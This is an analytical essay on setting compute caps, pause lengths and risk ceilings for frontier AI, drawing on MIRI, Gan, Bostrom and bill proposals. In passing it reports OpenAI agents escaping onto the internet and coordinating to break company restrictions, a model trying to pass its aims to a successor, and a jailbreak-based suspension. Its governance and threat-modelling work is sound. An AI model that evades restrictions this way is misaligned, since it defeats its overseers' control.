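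A high cap is easier to enforce than a low one, so ease of enforcement cannot explain why MIRI's figure is so low. The next table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach each cap at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, close to the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The last column draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what inspectors could find.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Ease of detection |
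|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years | Fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Usually visible to satellites, unless someone hides them |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months | Difficult to hide |

A secret facility with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap in 12 days but would need 32 years to exceed Aguirre's. From above, it would look much like any other commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as a cap is lowered. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would still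 leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Drafters of earlier treaties sometimes exempted activities that were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions for this reason. In their own draft, they kept the low cap and accepted that it would require tracking sets of as few as 16 chips.

Limiting economic costs is another reason to set the cap high. Kumar and Manning's median projection is that two models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, so a cap there would affect almost nothing that companies already sell. A cap at 10^24 would end the training of new frontier models and of many models well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think the danger outweighs these losses.

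The remaining disagreement is about regulators. Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals would let developers train models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP if they have a licence. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training in that entire range. All three proposals set the ban a hundred times above the point where oversight begins, but both limits in the MIRI proposal are a thousand times lower than in the other two. Licensing makes sense only if officials can tell which models in the range are safe, or can require changes that make them safe. Scher and colleagues deny that officials can do either, writing that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

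Differences in safety margin and in the view of licensing can together explain why the caps differ by a factor of 1,000, without any disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The structure of the proposals supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since Aguirre and Miotti might also have chosen 10^27 to spare existing products. If it is right, the most useful evidence for choosing between the caps would come from testing whether inspectors can recognise a dangerous model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and another survey on the probability of extinction would help much less.

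### Choosing low because the dangerous level is unknown

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, suggests an even stricter limit, that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Their reason is that nobody knows how many chips would be dangerous, so the safest course is to choose a limit that is almost certainly below the dangerous number.

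Eight is convenient because manufacturers sell H100s in servers of eight. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, eight chips would take about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. Halving MIRI's 16-chip limit doubles the time a cheater needs, a modest gain compared with the differences between the caps.

Critics can object that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If ignorance justifies a cap of eight chips, it seems to justify a cap of four, then one, and then a ban on gaming computers. The D.C. Circuit made the same objection to the EPA's ozone standard.

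Defenders can reply that one error is worse than the other, but not infinitely worse. A drafter should lower the cap only as long as each step prevents more expected harm than it costs. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $1,000 trillion. The table uses invented numbers for a drafter's estimate of the probability that a permitted model would cause that catastrophe, and for the cost of each cap. The last three columns are in trillions of dollars.

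| Cap | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Cost of the ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 35% | 350 | 1 | 351 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15% | 150 | 3 | 153 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5% | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.01% | 0.1 | 70 | 70 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.001% | 0.01 | 120 | 120 |

The total is lowest with a cap of 10^24. A lower cap affects more ordinary work and removes little additional risk. The drafter also has good reason to lean towards strictness, because a cap ten times too high adds $28 trillion to the total, compared with $11 trillion for one ten times too low.

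Assuming a worse catastrophe lowers the best cap, but tightening the cap beyond some point still raises the total. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, the loss is $80,000 trillion. The total is then $820 trillion with a cap of 10^24, $120 trillion at 10^23 and $78 trillion at 10^22, but rises to about $121 trillion at 10^21.

So the objection works only against someone who says the dangerous level is unknown and does not try to estimate these quantities. The best cap in the extinction case depends on whether the chance of catastrophe at 10^23 FLOP is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. If the last three probabilities in the table were all ten times smaller, the best cap would move from 10^22 to 10^23. No experiment can distinguish such small probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of this kind too unreliable for policy.

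People have used dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and several trained with more than 10^26, without a catastrophe. This is evidence that the dangerous level isn't very low with the algorithms used for those models. It isn't conclusive, because someone could still find a dangerous use for an existing model or make it more capable with further training. But a drafter who proposes a cap below the training compute of models already in wide use should explain why this record isn't reassuring enough. Scher and colleagues point to future improvements in algorithms.

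A lower cap is not always safer. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips rather than fewer partly because smaller sets are increasingly impractical to find, although they would let officials reduce the limit to eight if necessary. If a government refused to join an agreement because enforcing an eight-chip limit meant searching private homes, the world could be less safe than under a 1,000-chip limit that everyone accepted. The invented table leaves out this risk because it assumes that people obey whatever cap the drafter chooses.

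### Breakout time

Another reason arms controllers set limits below the dangerous level is to guard against "breakout", an open or secret rush to build a forbidden weapon before other governments can respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. The agreement limited even low-enriched uranium, which cannot destroy a city, because a large stock would have shortened that time.

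Applied to AI, the argument is that a higher cap leaves a violator with less further training to do before reaching a dangerous model. A model could be safe in itself and still be too close to a dangerous one to permit. The cap should then be low enough that getting from there to a dangerous model takes longer than detecting and stopping the violation.

The size of this effect depends on where the cap is. Suppose that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and that a government secretly continues training a legal model on 10,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Suppose also that it can build on all the training the model has already had. The time it needs is:

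- from a model of 10^24 FLOP: 99 percent of the work remains, or 115 days
- from a model of 10^25 FLOP: 90 percent remains, or 104 days
- from a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP: half remains, or 58 days

Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 shortens the inspectors' time by only about ten days. In terms of compute, breakout time is therefore a strong reason to keep a cap well below the dangerous level but a weak reason to prefer 10^24 to 10^25. But if danger began at 2 × 10^25, the same increase would almost halve the remaining distance. If danger begins at or below 10^27, Aguirre's and Miotti's caps leave no distance, and safety depends entirely on their licensing systems.

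The calculation leaves out research. AI companies already use their best models to write code and run experiments, so a more capable model trained legally under the cap would also help a violator find shortcuts. Raising the cap tenfold could therefore take away much more than ten days. Nobody has measured this effect, so a drafter who relies on it should give a range.

The number of chips a violator can use has a larger and more certain effect. With 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000, the 115 days fall to less than 12. The MIRI draft would let data centres of that size keep running existing models, so a government that expelled the inspectors could begin a forbidden run almost at once. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, and estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose the more permissive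 version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on monitoring and the threat of a forceful response. Their draft would also gather chips in declared facilities, which other governments could disable more easily, and would let the parties limit chip production.

Aguirre's and Miotti's speed limits address timing more directly. Dividing the cap on total compute by the speed limit gives the shortest time in which a developer who obeys the speed limit could reach the cap. With Miotti's limits, that is 10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years. With Aguirre's, it is 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about four months. Both proposals also set lower limits at which licensing begins, and dividing those gives the same time within each proposal, which suggests that each drafter chose the totals and speeds together. A violator would ignore the speed limit but would first have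 to assemble a faster cluster, which would give inspectors a chance to notice.

Breakout time can justify a particular cap only in combination with other figures. A drafter who invokes breakout time should state how many chips a violator could obtain, how quickly inspectors would notice, and how long a response would take. Scher and colleagues discuss all three but do not combine them to estimate how much warning a cap of 10^24 FLOP would give.

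### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains two bans, a temporary one that depends on a compute figure and a permanent one on superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define in words rather than by compute. Their definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

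The MIRI draft defines superintelligence more narrowly, as an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. A system could match people at many kinds of office work without being able to do that. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet Sanders and Casar's definition, and a company would reply that its models still fail at many things people find easy. A court would have to settle the question under a law with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", which generally means dissolution, for companies.

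The House bill would cap training at 10^25 FLOP during its temporary pause, ten times the cap that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose for new models. The bill is stricter on existing models above the cap, because it forbids even fine-tuning them, while Scher and colleagues would allow further training up to 10^23 FLOP.

The pause would end once the new agency has its rules and a process for reviewing models in place. Nobody would have to find that advanced AI had become safe, although the agency could write that requirement into its rules. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Sanders and Casar's condition could be met much sooner, so a cap set too low would do less harm. But Congress or a president could prolong the pause by failing to fund or staff the agency.

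Sanders and Casar argued at length for a pause when they announced the bill in September, on the day OpenAI released its model Astra. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The release also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards.

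All of this supports having some limit, but it gives no reason to choose 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26. Neither the press release nor the sponsors' summary of the bill includes a compute figure or explains how to choose one.

The sponsors could have given good reasons for preferring 10^25 to 10^26. They want to stop companies from making the most powerful systems more powerful, and a cap at 10^26 would have allowed most leading models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-5. Companies that sell in Europe must also already know whether a model exceeds 10^25. These reasons do not rule out 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25, however.

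It is harder to justify forbidding the harmless work that falls above the cap. Kumar and Manning project that 53 models will be between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. These probably include some of the best models in the world and many that only match what competitors achieved a year or two earlier. The sponsors could argue that briefly pausing work on all 53 is better than missing the dangerous ones. They could also exempt models that perform no better than those anyone can download.

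A separate U.S. Senate bill would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sanders and Casar's bill, which would halt work on models above 10^25, therefore sets a lower threshold for a heavier restriction. That can be consistent, because a testing programme has limited staff and a pause is supposed to stop everyone near the frontier. But it leaves Sanders and Casar with more to justify, and so far they have published less about their number than the EU did about the same one.

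## Setting the length of a pause

The Sanders and Casar bill gives a compute figure for its pause but no length in months. The lengths in other proposals range from six months in the open letter of March 2023 to 20 years in Miotti's A Narrow Path. A drafter can derive a length from how long the necessary work will take, how long a rival will need to catch up, how long governments can enforce the pause, or a model that weighs the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks. The work sets a minimum length, and rivals and enforcement set a maximum. If the minimum is longer than the maximum, no length can satisfy both, and the drafter has to change the other terms of the pause.

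### The time that the work needs

A Narrow Path proposes restrictions strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while licensed developers continue to improve weaker systems. In that time, governments would set up national regulators, then an international system of oversight, and eventually support a science of intelligence that lets engineers predict what a system can do before they build it. But the plan does not derive the 20 years from estimates of how long these tasks would take, so someone who thinks the science needs 40 years, or that all the tasks together need only 10, has no specific estimate to dispute.

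The "extra year or two" in Amodei's September 2026 essay isn't derived from a list of tasks either. The steps he proposed include independent monitors, common safety standards among democracies, and ways to make Chinese developers comply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). These are ways to slow down rather than tasks to finish during the slowdown. A remark about the benefit of delay doesn't need a derivation, but a legislator who turned it into a two-year pause would have to supply one.

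A drafter can derive the length of a pause from the work it allows time for, by listing the tasks and identifying which have to wait for others. Suppose a government wants to end its pause once inspectors can tell whether a model is hiding its aims. Researchers need two to five years to develop the test. Meanwhile, the government needs one to two years to recruit inspectors and give them legal powers. Applying the test to the leading models takes another year and cannot start until both the test and the inspectors are ready. The pause should then last three to six years. Hiring inspectors faster would not shorten it, because they would still have to wait for the test.

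The five-year figure is the least reliable in this example. A government can estimate how long recruitment takes from the records of other agencies, but nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims, and the research might fail.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a rate for safety research, although only inside a model. In his model, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month, and each unit divides the danger at every later stage of development by about 2.7. One can use that rate to calculate how long research must continue to reach a given goal (ln is the natural logarithm):

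- to halve the danger: ln 2 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 8 months
- to cut it to a tenth: ln 10 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 27 months
- to cut it to a hundredth: ln 100 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 54 months

Gan chose the 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, the improvement that the AI Futures Project had guessed a good regulatory regime could achieve. If research went half as fast, every length in the list would double. His calculation also assumes that researchers learn equally fast whatever models they have. If they learn mainly by studying stronger models, they would learn less in each further year of a long pause and might never reach the goal.

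### The time before a rival catches up

A country that pauses alone can stop only for as long as its rivals would need to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and they would have less and less to borrow once American progress stopped.

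Gan turned this reasoning into a formula. If *s* is the share of the rival's current progress that it borrows from the leader, and the rival is otherwise keeping pace, then:

catch-up time = lead × −ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The table applies the formula to the range of leads that the AI Futures Project gives.

| Share of progress borrowed | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
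| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50 percent | 5.5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 80 percent | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 90 percent | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months |

The one-year estimate is consistent with a six-month lead and a borrowed share of 80 percent. But nobody has measured that share. Gan derived it from the one-year estimate, so it gives the estimate no independent support. On these assumptions, a unilateral pause could last from 4 to 20 months before the rival caught up.

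The estimate also predates the latest American restrictions. In November 2026 the US government said it would require data centres to obtain a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the short-term effect of this and earlier measures a "total lockdown", according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). But Alibaba says it is already training its next models on chips of its own design. In Gan's model, the rival's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5 if its own research slows by a quarter, and to about 15 if it borrows at half the rate. So even successful restrictions would add only months to a unilateral pause.

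A drafter should propose a pause shorter than the rival's estimated catch-up time. If a government pauses for 12 months and the true figure is 8, the rival is ahead for four months. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 12 months also has no time left to respond to anything when it restarts. A cautious drafter could start from the eight months in the table for a four-month lead, subtract two months for restarting work, and propose a six-month pause. The AI Futures Project would let the US speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, which helps only if someone can measure the remaining lead during the pause.

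The benefit of such a pause depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from its rival's AI. If it can, a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the probability of a global catastrophe in Gan's simulation from 80 to 29 percent. If the rival continues to the end regardless, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's calibration, the rival's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed, so a leader that stayed above that speed would never lose its lead. But slowing down this way would add very little safety. If the leader used just enough compute to stay ahead until it finished, the probability of catastrophe would be 72 percent, mostly because of the risks the rival takes in the meantime.

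A government that can delay AI development by about a year also has to decide when to do so. The AI Futures Project would concentrate the delay late in development, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. It recommends aggressive measures starting around when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. Gan's model also supports pausing at that point, but not much later, because waiting with a more capable AI is itself dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. The two views differ on how much more researchers can learn from stronger models. A proposal that states only a number of months does not address when the pause should begin.

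### The time for which governments can enforce a pause

If the US and China pause together, neither has to fear the other's open progress, so the pause can last as long as they can prevent anyone from cheating. The length of the "hardwired pause" of October 2026 comes mainly from this limit. Governments would phase out old chips as manufacturers switched to ones that can only run approved models.

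Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* says a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The article is by three of the plan's authors, including the economist Barry Eichengreen, and its argument relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German company. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

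That would support a figure of about ten years if every country were starting from nothing, but China is not. William Fithian, who also co-wrote the article, told Nautilus that China can already build the second-best type of lithography machine, though it still needs components from abroad.

The supply chain also limits only new chips. A cheater could use existing ones, and would need fewer of them each year as algorithms improved. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, or roughly 500,000 chip-months. Suppose that a dangerous model would take ten times as much training. The time until a hidden set of chips could train it within a year is:

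years = ln(5,000,000 ÷ (12 × number of chips)) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Hidden chips | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 10,000 | 3.4 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 years | 2 years | 3.5 years |

MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year. At that rate, no pause in the table remains enforceable for ten years. A ten-year pause becomes realistic if inspectors find all but a few thousand chips and the pause slows algorithmic progress. The pause might slow progress because researchers could no longer test new methods at a large scale. Registering existing hardware therefore matters as much as designing the new chips. Fithian told Nautilus that equipment this expensive leaves long paper trails in sales and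 tax records, which would help inspectors find it. The Mint article accepts that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that introduces Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that any pause policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Each year, algorithmic progress shrinks the run needed to train a dangerous model, bringing it closer to that point. A drafter who bases a pause's length on enforceability therefore needs to estimate the breakdown point, the size of run needed to train a dangerous model today, and how fast that size is falling. The public case for the hardwired pause mentions all three but gives little detail on the last, which affects the length most.

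AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, includes a shorter pause. In Gan's summary, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. The dates come from a scenario, a year-by-year story about what would happen if governments took the group's advice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that without intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. He said they chose 2030 partly because an earlier scenario had already used 2027, although 2030 was also the median forecast of the co-author who led the project. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner.

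Writing a scenario is a good way to check whether the steps of a plan fit together, but it doesn't show that five years is the right length for the pause, or that inspectors could keep it going for that long.

Plan A also has to deal with the unused compute that accumulates during a long agreement, which the AI Futures Project warns could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, there would be about 1,000 times as much after five years. To discourage either side from using the stockpiled compute, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction."

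There is little evidence on whether progress jumps after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical cases, including the land speed record. Progress on that record stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963. It was then extremely fast for two years, but did not quite return to the earlier trend. After an earlier pause in the same record, progress did not catch up at all. The hardwired pause would reduce any jump by halting the production of training chips, so that fewer would be available when it ended.

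### The best delay in Bostrom's model

A drafter can also ask which delay gives the best result overall. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom does this for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and death.

In the simplest version of the question, superintelligence arrives now or never. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years if it went well and kill everyone at once if it didn't. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true up to a 97 percent risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same percentage. This is the break-even point for life expectancy, not a claim that such a risk would be acceptable.

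Timing matters because the risk may fall while people wait. As a simplified example, suppose that 1 percent of the people alive today die each year, so each year of delay loses 1 percent of the possible benefit, and that safety research lowers the risk by a tenth of its current level each year. If the risk is 50 percent, a year's wait lowers it to 45 percent and raises the chance of survival from 50 to 55 percent. That relative gain of 10 percent exceeds the 1 percent loss, so waiting is worth it. Once the risk is down to about 9 percent, another year raises the chance of survival only from 91 to 92 percent. The gain then just matches the loss, and people should stop waiting. The table gives the best delay for other inputs.

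| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1 percent of itself a year | Risk falls by a tenth a year | Risk halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | No delay | 8 years | 4 years |
| 50 percent | No delay | 17 years | 5 years |
| 80 percent | 47 years | 21 years | 6 years |

A higher initial risk never shortens the best delay, but faster safety research can lengthen or shorten it. Waiting may not be worthwhile if research achieves almost nothing, but a long wait is if research works moderately well. If it works very well, people get most of the benefit within a few years. Two people who agree on a 50 percent risk can therefore disagree about whether to wait 17 years or not at all, because only one of them expects safety research to succeed.

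Bostrom's fuller models add further inputs, such as a discount on benefits that lie far in the future and an assumption that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. Both can favour waiting, because they make a very long life worth less relative to the ordinary years that a catastrophe would take away. If superintelligence would also make life much better, each year of delay loses more, which favours haste. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off also shortens the best delay. For many inputs, he recommends moving quickly until a system is capable enough, then pausing briefly before its full deployment. That pattern makes sense if safety research is most productive once researchers can study the finished system. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

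All of this leaves out future generations. For someone who counts them, the loss from a year's delay is a far smaller share of what is at stake. If that share is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the best delay for a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 17 years to about 60. The choice between these two lengths depends on whose lives count, which no evidence about AI could settle.

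Bostrom advises readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says he set aside how to minimise the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to quote the calculation as support for acceleration, although it assumes away most of the practical and moral problems. The reply was that the interests of people now alive may be one part of a more plausible view, and are worth analysing separately. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also means nobody should copy a duration from it into a law.

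### How long an agreement holds in Gan's model

Gan estimates that if two rival countries both keep to a pause, and whichever finishes first afterwards ends the danger from the other, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 percent with no pause to 27 percent after one year, 7 percent after two, 2.3 percent after three and 1.5 percent after four. The second year removes about 20 percentage points and the fourth less than one. Anyone who gives weight to the downsides of delay would choose a pause of about two or three years.

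Gan doubts that the two countries would keep to the pause for that long. Both continue to build data centres, so a country that starts to cheat later has more compute to cheat with. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to match the leader's models. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither country's models have improved. The later the cheating starts, the less time the other country has to discover it and respond.

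To find out when this breaks the agreement, Gan assigns each country a payoff for every outcome. Cooperation is worth 2.5, cheating successfully 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the race resumes. Monitoring costs 27 for each unit of intensity, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a continuing violation. The calculation then has four steps:

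- Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.
- Inspectors who have 12 months to reach that chance need an intensity of 0.032. If they have half the time, they need twice the intensity.
- Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race, so the intensity cannot exceed (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056.
- At the highest affordable intensity, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of detection.

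By month 18.9 of the pause, the time a cheater needs has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

Negotiators can postpone that date. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until month 31.8. By then, a cheater would have too little of the example's 36-month pause left to catch up.

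| Change to Gan's baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched and verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a violation | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control after a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
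| The follower has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing | Never holds |

These months follow from numbers that Gan chose. He writes that he had no evidence to guide his choice of values for survival and strategic control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. In the payoffs he also assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe with cooperation and 40 percent with a race, but his simulation gives 2.3 and 80 percent. With the simulated figures, the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather do nothing than restart, so it could not deter the cheating.

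The standard of deterrence is also weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both governments paid the most they were willing to, inspectors would have a less than even chance of catching a violation that began on the first day. A government that feared extinction would hardly accept those odds, even if the incentives balanced in theory.

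Even if the inputs change, a pause becomes harder to police as long as compute grows, and an inspection system that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third. Plan A's five-year pause is almost twice as long as the most favourable case in the table, so its inspectors would have to be much cheaper or faster than Gan assumes, or the two countries would have to stop building up compute. In his model, stopping the buildup would keep the pause from getting harder to police, because the time a cheater needs shrinks only as research capacity grows. The hardwired pause would stop the buildup of training chips, although algorithmic progress would still help a cheater.

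### An end date or an exit condition

After settling on a range of durations, a drafter has to decide what ends the pause. A fixed date is easy to verify, and companies can plan around it. It can also discourage cheating. In Gan's model, a country has little to gain from starting a secret project if the pause will end before the project could catch up. If catching up would take 12 months, two countries could agree to pause for six months at a time. After two years the same project would need only 5.7 months, so the terms would have to become shorter. This works only if both countries are willing to resume development at the end of a term. If each expects the other to renew automatically, the short terms add up to one long pause.

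A pause with a fixed end date ends whether or not the work is done. In the earlier example, the test for hidden aims took two to five years to develop, so a four-year pause could end before anyone had used it. A legislature could extend the pause, but it would have to act in time and despite opposition from companies that had waited four years to resume. If extensions become routine, the pause turns permanent without anyone having argued that it should.

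An exit condition avoids an arbitrary date. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. But a condition can be impossible to satisfy. In June 2026 the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable model and said it could return once the company had fixed a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, argued that nobody could meet this condition, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding weaknesses in it. He still thought the suspension had almost an even chance of ending within weeks. The suspension banned the use of a finished model and did not pause development, but a pause with an impossible condition would likewise last until politicians lost interest in it.

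A condition can also end a pause too early, especially if the people who want to resume decide when it has been met. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI paused the training of new models after its agents broke out of testing in July, and that the company promised stronger defences and had resumed training by mid-September. OpenAI was judging its own work when it decided to resume, though it may have judged correctly.

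A dangerous model can pass even an independent test if its developers may repeat the test. Suppose a panel reviews the evidence every six months and has a 10 percent chance at each review of wrongly declaring AI safe. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong declaration in five years, or ten reviews, is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent. If a second panel has to agree, and its mistakes are also independent, the chance per review falls to 1 percent and the five-year chance to about 10 percent. An exit condition therefore needs a rule on how often the panel meets as well as on how many people have to agree.

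Neither a fixed end date nor a condition for ending a pause prevents a country from withdrawing early. The US withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, years before its main limits were due to expire. *AI breakout time*, an essay that recommends the agreement's design as a model for AI, attributes the collapse to domestic and geopolitical pressures largely unrelated to that design.

Many drafters will want both a condition and a date, and they must then state what happens if the date arrives and the condition has not been met. If the pause lapses by default, the burden is on those who want to continue it, and a deadlocked legislature will end it by doing nothing. If it continues by default, the same deadlock prolongs it. A drafter who thinks that resuming too early could be fatal has reason to let the pause continue, while one who mainly fears a permanent ban, or an agreement that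 becomes impossible to police, has reason to let it lapse. A "two-year" pause can have either default, so legislators cannot tell from the number alone what they are voting for.

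## Setting a limit on the risk itself

Compute and time are proxies for a danger that nobody can measure directly. A risk ceiling limits the probability of catastrophe itself. Under the ceiling the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026, a company could train a model of any size, as long as independent assessors judged that its work over the coming period would keep the risk below the limit.

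A ceiling on risk rewards precautions that a compute cap ignores or even penalises. Suppose a company could switch to a training method that is safer but needs ten times as much compute. The switch would use up its allowance ten times faster under a cap on FLOP, but would leave it further below its limit under a risk ceiling. Withdrawing a model that staff had caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor would also bring the company further below the ceiling. However, a regulator can count operations and months, but has to take a probability on trust. The assessors who estimate the risk, rather than the drafter who sets the limit, therefore have to do most of the justifying.

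### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project considers the period between AI fully automating coding and AI outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. As an example, it supposes that this transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling might lower that chance to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. Three frontier companies would then each add an average of roughly 1 percent of takeover risk a month. The group does not show its arithmetic or state how many months the average covers, so the following reconstruction is not its own.

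Monthly probabilities do not simply add up, because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. Hazards do. A hazard is the rate at which the catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already, and a cumulative hazard of *H* corresponds to a total probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). For a total of 40 percent:

- −ln(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.51 for all three companies together
- 0.51 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17 for each company
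- 0.17 ÷ 17 months ≈ 1 percent a month
- 0.17 ÷ 30 months ≈ 0.57 percent a month

Seventeen months is close to the 18 that the transition would take without regulation, but the ceiling is meant to slow the companies down. If it added the year or so that China would need to catch up, the transition would last 30 months, and the average would have to be 0.57 percent.

| Length of the transition | Monthly average per company for a 40 percent total | Total risk if three companies each incur 1 percent a month |
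|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 percent | 30 percent |
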